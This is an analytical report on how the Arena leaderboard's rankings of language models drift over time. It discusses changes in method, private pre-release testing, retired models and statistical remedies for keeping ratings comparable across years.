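Arena released a public dataset of its past leaderboards in April 2026. According to Arena, it includes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. Which model was ahead at a given time can depend on the version used. In the 2024 ranking without style control, GPT-4o mini was 6th and Claude 3 Opus 16th, which would mean that a small, cheap model had overtaken Anthropic's largest one within months. With style control, the same votes put Opus 10th and GPT-4o mini 11th.

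In July 2026, Arena added another optional ranking, which combines votes with an estimate of how factually correct the answers are. Arena checks only a sample of comparisons for factual accuracy. The ranking could correct for voters who reward confident mistakes, but its scores are calculated differently from those in the other two rankings.

### Arena's other changes of method

Since July 2025, Arena has several times changed which votes it counts and how it weights them. Its changelog describes each change but gives no figures for how far scores moved.

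| Change | Applied to old votes? | What Arena published about the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2025: stricter limits on repeated prompts and on attempts to identify a model | Apparently | Share of votes removed: about 10% and under 4% |
| 23 July 2025: new weights for votes | Yes | Wider margins of error and more ties |
| 17 September 2025: filter on anomalous voters | Not stated | Nothing |
| 13 January 2026: new data pipeline | Yes | "Minimal adjustments" to rankings |
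| 12 May 2026: votes from comparisons in direct chats | Added votes back to March | Scores may "shift slightly" |

The July 2025 limit on repeated prompts applies to the most frequent 0.5% of prompts. Arena keeps a fixed number of votes for each of these and discards the rest. The share removed is about half the share that Singh and colleagues found to be duplicates, presumably because less common repeats stay in.

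Removing a tenth of the votes can matter because the top models' scores are so close. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that deleting two votes, 0.003% of the data, was enough to change the leader from one version of GPT-4 Turbo to another. In both votes, the second version had lost to a much weaker model, Vicuna-13B or StripedHyena, which lowers a score far more than losing to an equal does. Deleting the two votes would hardly have changed the scores, so the result is a reason to distrust first place but not the whole scale.

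The new weights, introduced nine days later, reduce the influence of comparisons that appear often. If a single strength per model explained every result, this would add noise but leave scores the same on average. Otherwise, the scores depend on the weights. In the earlier example with models A, B and C, C does worse against A than its results against B would suggest. B scores 1186 when all three pairs count equally, but would score 1214 if the votes between A and C were ignored. Giving those votes less weight without ignoring them would put B's score between the two.

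Arena's filter on anomalous voters should widen the gaps between models, because it targets users who vote arbitrarily. If 5% of votes had been random, a true gap of 200 points would have appeared as 188, and removing those votes would restore it to 200. If Arena also applied the filter to old votes, gaps between old models widened too, and scores saved before September 2025 need a correction. Otherwise, the gaps between old models are still slightly too narrow compared with those between new ones.

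The January 2026 pipeline applied existing filters more consistently to all votes. Arena warned that models and leaderboards with few votes might move more than others.

The May 2026 change altered the kind of vote more than the other changes did. Since March, Arena had been turning 10% of its one-model chats into comparisons between two random models. Arena discards the comparison if the user skips the vote, so these votes contain no ties. The lack of ties can also widen rating gaps. A model that wins 50% of its comparisons, loses 30% and ties 20% scores 60% if ties count as half a win, and leads by 70 points. If the users who would have chosen a tie skip instead, it wins 62.5% and leads by 89 points.

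Arena corrects for two biases in these votes. The first favours the answer on the left, and it mostly averages out when Arena assigns sides at random. The second favours models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier part of the chat. This bias would not average out, because a company whose models people often choose for direct chats would benefit more often. Gemini models had a similar advantage in 2025 when they continued a conversation begun by another Gemini model.

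Some indirect evidence suggests that the 2026 changes had little effect on leading models' scores. Claude Opus 4.6's score barely moved between February and November, even though Arena's total text votes grew from 6.8 million in June to 9.2 million in November. Other models' scores may have shifted more, and this report has no similar check for the 2025 changes.

Recomputing old votes makes the current list fairer, because the same rules then apply to every model on it, but it leaves previously saved scores out of date. Arena handled this better on its newer Agent leaderboard, which scores models on their behaviour in longer tasks. In September 2026 it replaced a measure of whether models fixed a mistake after a user corrected them. Arena observed that the newest models needed fewer corrections, and the measure had started to hide this progress because it gave no credit for getting things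 right the first time. Arena changed a second measure in October for a similar reason and promised to publish recalculated past scores for both.

### The case for a live prompt mix

Arena regards its changing prompts as a strength. LMArena describes the site as shaped by how people actually use AI, and Arena contrasts its reliance on community judgment with "static benchmarks". Current prompts are the right test for someone choosing a model today, because people now give models long coding tasks that hardly any model could have handled in 2023. A leaderboard that still used 2023 prompts would miss much of what makes a new model better, and the best models would eventually be hard to tell apart on it.

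A growing share of coding prompts on Arena is weak evidence that people everywhere use AI more for coding, because Arena's prompts come from people who visit the site. Singh and colleagues point out that its users lean towards developers and that the site limited prompts to 12,000 characters. In one set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Some changes in the mix of prompts also came from Arena's own decisions, such as adding a Chinese leaderboard or drawing votes from direct chats.

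A change in the gap between two models can therefore have several causes. Someone who sees X's lead over Y shrink from 100 points to 14 can't tell whether Y improved, X's service got worse or users started asking for more code. Category lists help because the number of coding prompts doesn't change the gap between X and Y on coding, but they only help as long as the category stays the same. In October 2025, Arena removed prompts that merely looked like code from its coding category and applied the new rule to old votes as well. Reweighting all votes to one fixed mix would be a more complete remedy.

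Arena's main list doesn't fully reflect current use either. About 26% of the votes behind the 22 November list had been added since 10 June. New models have votes only on recent prompts, while models that left the site in 2023 have none on prompts from 2026. When Singh and colleagues simulated this situation, retiring one of four models before the tasks changed produced a different ranking.

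## What happens when models enter and leave

A company can test an unreleased model on Arena under an anonymous label. Arena tells the company the score, and the company can withdraw the model without the public seeing it. If a company tests several versions this way and releases the one with the highest score, that score will usually be too high.

### Choosing the best of several versions

A measured score combines a model's strength with luck in the votes. With about 3,000 votes, the luck typically amounts to some 5 points in either direction. Suppose a company tests 10 versions that are equally good. The highest of the 10 scores will be about 8 points too high on average, because the company has picked the luckiest version. With 50 versions, the average excess is about 11 points. Singh and colleagues write the general result for N versions as

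E[ max(β̂₁, …, β̂N) ] > E[ β̂k ]

where β̂k is the measured strength of version k.

Real versions also differ in quality, so the winner's lead comes partly from luck and partly from the company having found a version that Arena's users prefer. New votes gradually remove only the part due to luck.

Singh and colleagues estimated how common private testing was by collecting Arena comparisons from January to March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 models to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's vision leaderboard. These counts are approximate because models sometimes give the wrong maker's name.

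They also simulated the effect on scores, using versions with an average strength of 1200. Their paper says in one place that testing 10 versions raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. These results can't both be right for the same simulation, since testing more versions should give a larger gain. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, the first result requires a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27.

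Arena replied that the simulation had nothing to do with its site, because the researchers had chosen the spread of the scores themselves. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That matches the figure for luck alone in the example above, so it seems to leave out real differences between versions. Arena argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. This is a fair defence of the ranking as a measure of what Arena's users like, but a weaker one if the ranking is meant to measure general ability, because a company with 27 versions can choose the one that best suits those users.

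Singh and colleagues then tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena answered that the margins of error overlapped, and gave the lower score as 1054. With margins of about 21 points on each score, two copies of the same model should differ by 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. A company that always published the better of two such scores would still gain about 6 points on average.

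A second test used two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap is about 2.2 times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Versions of one model can therefore probably differ by more than Arena's figure of 11 points, though this is only one pair.

Private testing makes scores from different years harder to compare if companies do more of it in some years than in others. Arena first published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, so models that entered in 2023 probably benefited less from private testing.

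### How new scores settle

Arena argues that the bias quickly disappears as new users vote. A score that is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes should be about 3 points too high after 12,000, if the later votes are fair.

Weekly copies of the leaderboard allow a rough check. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarizes Arena's rankings in *AI大模型周榜* (2026). It listed Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in fifth place with 1496 points when the model entered at the start of August 2026, and in 22nd place with 1480 points five weeks later. Moonshot's Kimi K3's score hardly changed over a similar period, going from 1486 in mid-July, when IT之家 first listed it, to 1489 in early September.

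Four other models reached the top ten while they had few votes. The early score for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 comes from IT之家's copy of the 12 July list, and the later score comes from its copy of the 6 September list. Three of the other later scores come from IT之家's copy of the 22 November list, and the two scores without margins come from Arena's own list of that date.

| Model | Early score | Votes at that time | Later score | Change |
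|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1496 ±10 (2 August) | 3,327 | 1484 ±4 (22 November) | −12 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1499 ±10 (6 September) | 3,240 | 1493 (22 November) | −6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1504 ±11 (6 September) | 2,906 | 1503 ±5 (22 November) | −1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 1490 ±10 (12 July) | 3,750 | 1492 ±5 (6 September) | +2 |
| Kimi K3 | 1486 ±11 (19 July) | 3,024 | 1488 ±4 (22 November) | +2 |
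| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1494 ±9 (6 September) | 5,125 | 1498 (22 November) | +4 |

The six models lost about 2 points on average, which may overstate the usual fall because a model is more likely to appear in the top ten when luck has raised its rating. This check shows no sign that new models generally enter 10 or more points too high. It can't detect whether a company picked a version that suits Arena's voters, because that advantage would not fade.

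Qwen3.8-Max is the exception, and luck on entry doesn't fully explain its fall. Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Other Chinese AI Models Shine in Arena Rankings* (2026) still puts it at 1497 points on 10 August, so the fall came later that month. If we treat each published score as a rough average over votes, the model averaged 1496 over its first 3,300 votes, about 1475 over the next 10,000, and about 1486 over the 27,000 after that. A lucky start could explain the initial drop but not the later rise. Alibaba may have changed the service, or the prompts and voters in August may have suited the model less.

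Ranks moved much more than scores. Kimi K3 gained 2 points between July and November but fell from 9th place to 22nd, because better models had joined.

Arena uses a "preliminary" tag to warn readers about early scores. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, it planned to use such a tag only when a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The rule it adopted in September 2025 covers any model that Arena tested anonymously before release, but gives no exact number of votes for removing the tag, which stays until there are "enough fresh votes". Kimi K3 had the tag at the start of August, with 3,556 votes.

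A score can settle only while people keep voting on the model. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max-Preview joined the text leaderboard in May 2026. In early August it still had the tag, with 3,695 votes, slightly fewer than it had two weeks earlier. Arena had apparently stopped showing it to voters, so new votes will not correct any chance error in its score of 1475.

Early voters may also differ from later ones. In May 2026, two weeks after adding OpenAI's image generator GPT Image 2, Arena updated the model's score to reflect "Arena's full user base". The first score presumably came from a narrower group of voters, and more votes from that group would not have corrected it.

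### Adapting to the leaderboard

A company that tests a model on Arena receives the prompts as well as a score. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9% of the prompts with one test model and 19.4% with three. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. Arena still shares conversations with companies that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models.

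In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, training a small model on Arena data more than doubled its win rate on Arena-Hard. Arena objected that this was not a result from Arena, because Arena-Hard has fixed prompts and no human voters.

The objection is right about the size of the gain. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard's ranking has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that figure describes models in general and need not hold for a model trained on this kind of prompt. Such training may have raised the model's score with the judge more than it would with people. On the other hand, they trained only three versions, did not search for the best settings, and had less data than a large company could collect. Their experiment makes it plausible that training on Arena data improves a model's Arena score, but it doesn't show by how many points.

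A company's models can also drift towards what a leaderboard rewards without being trained on its data. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers who each add, in turn, a model designed to get the highest possible rating. Each model has some level of ability in several skills, and each prompt calls for a mixture of those skills. A rating based on average performance rises fastest when a developer improves the skill that the most prompts require. Over 32 runs, the models became steadily more specialised in the skills that were most common among the initial prompts.

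The specialisation grew stronger when the simulation also added new prompts, choosing those that best separated the existing models. Arena-Hard selects its prompts by a similar criterion. The simulation probably exaggerates the effect, because real developers have goals besides their Arena score, but it explains how scores can rise year after year while some abilities hardly improve.

The best-known case of adaptation is Llama 4 Maverick. When Meta announced the model in April 2025, it advertised the Arena score of an experimental version tuned for conversation, which ranked near the top. The version it released to the public ranked much lower. On Arena's list of 22 November 2026, the released Maverick is 260th. GPT-4.5, which reached first place a month before Maverick's launch, is 96th.

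Some of the experimental version's appeal came from its style, since its score dropped when researchers adjusted for emoji and tone. Anyone using that score to track Meta's progress would have seen a large jump in April 2025, then an apparent decline when the released model replaced the experimental one.

Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, require a company that wants a score published before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the company releases a different one, Arena removes the score until it has tested the public version. Arena's April 2026 policy allowed companies to choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, for their models on the site, but the current version no longer includes that permission. These rules should prevent a repeat of the Maverick case, but a company can still tune the model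 it releases to the tastes of Arena's voters.

### Retired models

When Singh and colleagues examined 243 public models in spring 2025, Arena's code listed 47 as retired. They found that Arena had in effect retired 205 without notice, because it had almost stopped showing them. The two groups must overlap, since they total more than 243. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of models with public weights.

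Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and it now keeps a public list of them. Its old policy let it retire a model after 3,000 votes if the same series had two newer models, or if more than three companies offered a better model at the same price or less. The current policy drops these thresholds and lets Arena retire a model that is no longer available to the public, that has a newer version, or that several companies can beat at a lower price.

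Leaderboards have a good statistical reason to retire weak models. A vote between two equal models gives about five times as much information about the gap between them as a vote that one side had a 95% chance of winning. Users also get better answers if they rarely see old models. But the remaining votes then no longer link old models to new ones.

Even leading models can quickly stop receiving votes. In the week to 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon gained about 6,400 votes. Over the same week, the vote totals for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 fell by 150 to 190 each, judging by IT之家's copy of the previous list. These small falls suggest that Arena had stopped collecting votes on the three models and had filtered out a few old votes. Claude Fable 5.2 joined the text list the same week, so its score of 1502, one point below that of Opus 4.6, may rest on few or no direct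 comparisons between the two.

### Old scores and new tasks

Retiring a model does the most harm when the mix of tasks changes afterwards. Singh and colleagues simulated four models, A to D, on two types of task. The first 1,000 comparisons came mostly from the first type, and the next 1,000 shifted towards the second. Model B had a 90% chance of beating D on the first type but only 20% on the second.

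If D stays, its results against B in both phases count. With equal numbers of votes on each type of task, B would win 55% of the votes and lead D by 35 points. If D retires after the first phase, B keeps most of the 382-point lead that a 90% win rate implies, although D would usually beat it on the new tasks. In the full simulation, D's retirement changed the whole ranking, leaving A and D lower, and B and C higher, than if D had stayed.

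The chosen probabilities are extreme, and few pairs of real models would swap places so completely. Singh and colleagues also treat the ranking with all four models present as the true one, but that ranking mixes two types of task and describes neither exactly. The mechanism is still real, because a coding model that Arena retired in 2024 can't benefit from the growth in coding prompts since then, while a similar model that stayed can.

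Arena states that its scores remain unbiased no matter how often it shows each model, because the fit reweights the votes. Reweighting works for pairs that voters rarely see, but if one model retired before the other arrived, there are no votes between them to reweight.

### Long chains of comparisons

When a batch fit compares two models only through a chain of other models, the estimated rating gap becomes less precise as the chain gets longer. With 1,000 votes between two nearly equal models, and no ties, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 11 points. If an old model connects to a new one only through four such links, the standard error doubles to about 22 points.

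Systematic errors build up faster than random ones. If each link overstates the newer model's lead by 5 points, perhaps because voters on newer prompts favour newer models, a chain of four links overstates the newest model's lead over the oldest by 20. More votes would reduce only the random error, and the published margin of error would not include the systematic error.

In the worst case, the votes don't determine the scores. A finite solution exists only if, for every way of dividing the models into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other. Suppose the models from 2026 won all hundred of their comparisons with the models from 2023. Raising the newer models' scores together would then always improve the fit, however large the gap already was.

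Singh and colleagues simulated a less extreme case with seven models whose true ratings ran from 1000 to 1450. After 2,000 comparisons spread over all pairs, the fitted ratings were in the correct order. When only certain pairs were compared, the fitted ratings of the bottom four were in the wrong order. Two of those models were only 50 points apart, so small errors could swap them.

Nobody has shown that Arena's network of comparisons has become disconnected. By November 2026, a long-lived model such as Opus 4.6 had been compared with models from most of the year. Ratings from 2023 and 2026 can be compared less reliably than ratings from February and November 2026, because the link between them depends on a chain of comparisons across several generations of models.

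### Near-copies of the same model

Many entries on the leaderboard are closely related models. Eight of the top 15 on the list of 22 November come from Anthropic, and they include Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 twice each, with different amounts of reasoning. In theory, these near-copies do not distort the ratings. If one strength per model explains every result, votes on an extra copy of model C repeat what the votes on C have already established.

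Adding a copy of a model can change the other models' relative scores when preferences are circular. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the three have equal scores. If an exact copy of C is added, B has a second opponent that it usually beats, and A has a second opponent that it usually loses to. The new fit puts B 17 points above the two copies of C and A 17 points below them. B leads A by 35 points, even though A still wins 60% of their direct comparisons.

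Giving each pair equal weight doesn't solve this, because the copy still counts as a separate opponent. A company could therefore help or hurt its rivals by listing several versions of a model. The effect on Arena is probably small, since Xu and colleagues found that such circles almost disappear when results are averaged over many prompts. It could be larger on a category leaderboard with few models.

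Liu and colleagues propose ratings that do not change when copies are added. They treat evaluation as a game with three players. The first chooses a prompt and scores when it separates the models. The second, the "king", chooses a model and scores when its answer wins. The third, the "rebel", chooses a model to beat the king's and is penalized for choosing the same one. At an equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own choices. A model's rating depends on how well the king would do by choosing it against the other two players' equilibrium choices.

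Ordinary methods for choosing among equilibria favour spreading weight evenly over the listed models or prompts, which gives copies too much weight. Liu and colleagues replace this with a measure under which copies share the weight of a single entry. This solves the copying problem but doesn't make scores comparable over time. A strong new model can change which opponents and prompts matter at the equilibrium, and so change older models' ratings even when preferences between those models stay the same.

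### How few votes can decide first place

The order at the top can also depend on very few results. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang and colleagues found that removing two votes could change Arena's leader. There are far too many combinations of votes to test them all, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones and fitted the scores again. Because they refitted the scores, any change of leader they report is certain, but the method can miss other small sets of votes that would also change the ranking.

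They found that leaderboards with human voters and those with model judges were similarly sensitive. MT-bench, a test with expert voters and carefully written prompts, was more stable. Rankings were also more sensitive when scores were close, because a smaller change can make two models swap places.

The test used tens of thousands of votes rather than today's millions. It was also designed to find the most damaging deletion, which random noise would rarely reproduce. The more practical lesson is that when a new model has only a few votes against old ones, a single surprising loss to a much weaker model can noticeably shift the whole comparison between generations. Retiring weak models makes such upsets rarer but leaves fewer votes to average them out.

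### Comparison with newcomers in chess

In chess, underrated newcomers take rating points from the players they meet, and the loss spreads through the pool. Overrated entrants on Arena affect other models much less. A model rated 11 points too high after 3,000 votes has won about 47 more votes than it should have. Across 100 opponents, that is roughly half a vote each, and many of those opponents have tens of thousands of votes. New votes then correct the model's score and its opponents' scores together.

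A retired model takes no points out of the pool, unlike a chess player who leaves with more points than they started with. The model's old votes continue to influence the scores of the models it was compared with.

Language model leaderboards have almost the same problem with poorly connected groups as chess ratings. Models from 2023 and 2026 are like chess players in two countries who rarely meet, so their ratings are linked mainly through a few shared opponents. The problem is harder to fix for models because many old ones are no longer available from the companies that ran them, whereas chess players can still travel to the same tournament.

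A junior player's rating becomes out of date as the player improves. By contrast, a company that learns from Arena's prompts releases a new model with its own score, and the old model's score stays correct. But the gap between the two scores overstates how much better the new model is at tasks unlike those on Arena.

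## Ways to keep ratings comparable

The third position on drift holds that scores from different dates are comparable only if they are deliberately linked. A link is something unchanged that both dates share, such as a frozen model or a stored prompt. Arena's links to its early years weaken whenever it retires an old model, so the most direct remedy is to keep some old models in new comparisons.

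### A panel of old models

A leaderboard's operator could choose a panel of several models with public weights, spread over the range of scores, and keep showing their answers to voters long after better models arrive. If the operator always runs these models with the same settings, a lasting change in the gaps between their scores must come from the prompts, the voters or the scoring rules. New models are also compared directly with the panel, so comparing them with old models no longer requires a long chain of matches through intermediate models.

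*JP-TL-Bench* works this way with an automatic judge. On a site with human voters, the main cost is votes. If one model wins a share p of n votes against another, the estimated gap between them has a standard error of

(400 / ln 10) / √( n p (1 − p) )

With n votes between two nearly equal models, the standard error of their rating gap is about 347/√n points. The change in that gap between two periods, with n votes in each, has a standard error of about 491/√n. For a 10-point change to equal two standard errors, a single pair needs about 9,700 votes per period. Even then, a true 10-point change would reach that threshold only half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time requires about 19,500 votes per period.

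| Gap between the two models | Votes per period to detect a 10-point change | Votes per period to detect a 5% stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9,700 | Not possible |
| 100 | 10,500 | 41,900 |
| 200 | 13,200 | 13,200 |
| 400 | 29,200 | 7,300 |
| 600 | 81,300 | 9,000 |

A stretch in the rating scale is easier to detect between models whose ratings are far apart, because a 5% stretch widens a 400-point gap by 20 points. Much beyond 400 points, the weaker model wins so rarely that detecting the stretch takes more votes again.

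A panel of four models spaced 200 points apart has three neighbouring pairs and would need about 40,000 votes a quarter. Judging by its published totals, Arena received about 1.3 million new text votes a quarter between June and November 2026, so the panel would take about 3% of them. The users who cast those votes would get two outdated answers, which is a drawback for a site that depends on volunteers. The operator would also have to keep the old models running.

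If every rating gap in the panel shrinks by 10%, the scale has probably compressed, and dividing all gaps by 0.9 would restore it. If some gaps grow while others shrink, a change in the mix of prompts is the more likely cause, and no single scaling factor can correct for that. Some changes don't show up in the panel at all. For example, voters might start submitting long coding tasks that all four old models fail, which would increase the new models' leads over them without affecting the gaps within the panel.

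A panel of reference models also becomes outdated. Once new models beat its strongest member 95% of the time, it needs a stronger member, and the old and new members must both collect votes for a while. If each change adds a standard error of 5 points and the errors are independent, nine changes add a combined standard error of 15 points.

### Why direct comparisons matter

All of this would matter less if one strength per model explained every result, because long chains of comparisons would then give the right answer on average. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested that assumption in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* on eight sets of results, including chess, tennis, StarCraft and 1.5 million Arena votes on 129 models. They checked whether adding information computed from a separate half of the games improved a Bradley–Terry fit. It should not help if the Bradley–Terry model is correct, but it did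 in all eight cases.

With 1.5 million votes, however, a test like this can detect even a tiny departure from the model. On the Arena data, the test rejected the model only after the researchers replaced their first choice of extra information. Prediction error gives a better idea of how much the departure matters. On a measure where lower is better and guessing 50% every time scores 0.693, Elo scored 0.6607 on Arena. A method that tracks the win rate of every pair scored 0.6619, and one that can represent circular preferences scored 0.6611. The single-strength model is wrong for Arena, but these more complicated methods predicted its votes no better.

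The order of the models is less safe when some pairs never meet. Tang and colleagues constructed an example with five competitors, four of which matter here. B beats C 60% of the time and does at least as well as C against everyone else, but the two never play each other. The recorded games are these:

- B beats D 70% of the time.
- D beats E 51% of the time.
- C beats E 99% of the time.

The chain through D puts B about 154 points above E, while C's own games put C about 799 points above E. The fit therefore ranks C 644 points above B, even though B is stronger. More games don't correct this, and the margins of error for B and C were still far apart after 10,000 simulated games, so a reader would have had no warning that the ranking was wrong.

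The example is extreme, but its pattern of games resembles a leaderboard on which old and new models never play each other and are compared only through other models. Tang and colleagues also prove that if opponents are matched at random, the fit ranks competitors by their average win rates, which would be the correct order in their example. A panel helps for the same reason, provided that its members play new models of all strengths, not only those close to their own.

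### Linking through common items

Exam boards have a similar problem, because they write a new exam every year and still want the marks to mean the same thing. One solution is to reuse some questions. Suppose last year's students answered 60% of the reused questions correctly and this year's answered 66%, but the average mark on the whole exam stayed the same. Then this year's students are probably stronger and the new questions harder. Item response theory, a family of statistical models, estimates the students' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together, so students who took different exams can be compared on one scale.

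A leaderboard with stored prompts could keep ratings comparable by replacing a third of the prompts at a time instead of all at once. It would then run a few old models on the new prompts, and the remaining prompts would link the versions. On a pairwise leaderboard, models that appear on two lists can link them in the same way.

Lists that re-centre their scores especially need this step. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on the French site Compar:IA, does so by setting the average rating to 1000. Suppose three unchanged models score 1000, 1100 and 1200 on an old list of this kind and 1120, 1210 and 1300 on a new one. The conversion is

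new score = 0.9 × old score + 220

which corrects both a shift and a stretch. A retired model that had 1300 on the old list would get 1390 on the new one.

Common items can change between periods. A reused exam question gets easier if it leaks, a prompt gets easier if its answer has entered the models' training data, and a developer can change a hosted model. The usual check is to estimate each item separately in both periods, fit the conversion and look for items far from it. For example, a fourth common model rated 1150 on the old list should be rated 1255 on the new one. If it is rated 1215, its developer may have changed it, and it should not be used for linking. Including it would flatten the conversion and give the retired model a rating of about 1373 instead of 1390.

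Checking whether common items still fit the conversion between old and new ratings requires several such items, most of them stable. With only two common models, the operator cannot tell from a changed gap which one moved or whether the scale stretched. If every reused prompt leaked at the same time, they would all still fit the conversion and the check would miss the leak. Most of the operator's work is keeping reused prompts private and running old models on new prompts while those models are still available.

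### Reweighting to a fixed prompt mix

Reweighting votes can correct for a changing prompt mix, which stable links don't do. The operator sorts prompts into categories, chooses a reference mix and weights each vote by its category's share in the reference mix divided by its share in the data. In the earlier example, model X's lead shrank from about 100 points to 14 when chat fell from 80% to 40% of prompts and coding rose from 20% to 60%. Giving each chat vote a weight of 2 and each coding vote a weight of one third recreates the old mix and restores X's original lead.

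The loss of precision is moderate in this case, as 10,000 votes weighted this way give about the same precision as 6,000 unweighted ones. The loss grows as the mix moves further from the reference. The method also assumes that prompts within a category stay the same, but coding prompts from 2026 may be much harder than those from 2023. A change of classifier, like Arena's in 2025, would require relabelling every old prompt. Weighting also can't help where there are no votes, as with day-long coding tasks in 2023.

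Choosing a prompt mix requires a judgment about what the score should measure. Publishing scores under both the 2023 mix and today's would show readers how much the scores depend on the prompts.

### Ratings by task or by prompt

Separate ratings for each category avoid choosing a mix, but each category then has its own arbitrary zero point. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, fit all categories together to avoid this. Each model m gets a base rating and an adjustment for each task:

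R(m, task) = R(m, base) + β(m, task)

A penalty on large adjustments pulls each adjustment β towards zero. Adding 40 points to every model's coding rating would not change any predictions, but it would increase the penalty, so the fitted ratings can no longer shift together in this way.

The gain is partly a matter of convention. Adding the same amount to every model's adjustment for a task changes only the penalty, so the best fit makes those adjustments average zero across models. If every model is poor at mathematics, the mathematics ratings won't show it. A positive adjustment means that a model does better on the task, relative to the other models in the pool, than its base rating would suggest.

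The method is more clearly useful for reducing the number of votes needed. A model's results on other tasks give a reasonable first guess for a new one, and Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that this cuts the cost of human evaluation on the new task by up to 77% when collecting 10,000 votes. Benchmark results can reduce the cost of rating a new model by up to 41%. But easy benchmarks place all models close together, so the researchers first had to rescale the win rates from them, which is itself a correction for stretch. The same fit can also estimate how a judge's biases affect ratings. Answer length moved ratings by about 41 points with human voters and 48 with an automatic judge. Answer order had little effect with human voters but moved ratings by about 38 points with the automatic judge.

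*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick et al., 2025) describes a language model trained to read a prompt and predict every model's strength on it. An operator could average the predicted win rates over a saved set of prompts, which would amount to reweighting without fixed categories. But if an old model has no votes on prompts like today's, its predicted strength on them is extrapolated from other prompts and models. A few hundred new votes on the old model would help check that prediction. The operator would also have to freeze or rerun the predictor, since retraining it could change old estimates.

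### Ratings that vary over time

The methods so far treat a model's strength as constant, at least for a given type of prompt. If a company changes a hosted model, a fit can instead let its strength vary. In Glickman's state-space model, a competitor's strength in one period equals its strength in the previous period plus a random change:

θ(i, t + 1) = θ(i, t) + ε,  where ε has mean 0 and standard deviation τ

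Results within a period follow the Bradley–Terry curve. Glicko simplifies the model by keeping only each player's latest rating and its uncertainty. Rémi Coulom's Whole-History Rating uses all the results to find each competitor's most probable rating history, so a game played today can change the estimate of a competitor's strength last year. TrueSkill Through Time also passes information forwards and backwards in time, and estimates the uncertainty at each date. Both need more computation than Elo, but this is hardly a problem with a few hundred language models.

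The choice of τ matters more. Suppose a hosted model gets 1,000 votes a month against well-measured opponents of about its own strength, and its developer replaces it overnight with a version 50 points weaker. If τ is 10 points a month, an estimate based on the votes so far falls by about 29 points after one month and 41 after two. If τ is 2, it falls by only about 8 points after one month and 33 after six. With a larger τ, the estimate reflects real changes sooner but also moves more with noise. Because a random walk assumes gradual change, it would be better to handle sudden replacements by letting strength jump on dates when a company announces an update.

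A sensible combination for Arena would hold models with public weights constant, as the panel, and let hosted models vary.

Without some constant of this kind, no time-varying fit can distinguish a uniform rise in strength from a shift of the scale. Every vote compares two answers from the same period, so adding 50 points to every strength in 2026 and none in 2025 would leave every predicted result in both years unchanged. Only the assumption about random changes separates the two histories, and it favours the one with the least movement. If all the continuing competitors improved equally, the fit would show no improvement. Setting the average score to zero, as *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) does, would not reveal the improvement either.

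Comparing ratings over time requires information from outside the pool of changing competitors. In chess, FIDE fixed the scale by decision in 2024 when it left ratings of 2000 and above unchanged, but computer analysis of moves is better evidence of playing strength. For language models, frozen models and questions with known answers can both serve as fixed points.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

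The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, builds a linked scale out of questions with known answers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method with researchers at Google DeepMind. It predicts model m's score on benchmark b as

score(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The formula is the Bradley–Terry curve with a benchmark in place of the second model. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

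Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, the expected score rises from 39% for a model rated 140 to 59% for one rated 150. On ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, it rises from 25% to 72%. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near 145 more sharply, but it becomes uninformative sooner as ratings move away from 145 in either direction.

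The index can detect a general rise in capability because benchmark questions stay the same. If all new models are better, they score higher, and the average can rise because it isn't fixed. The index also excludes Elo-style leaderboards, which don't give scores between 0 and 1, so it can serve as an outside check on Arena.

Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the formula's predictions, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes, so the scale's zero point and unit have to be chosen. Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

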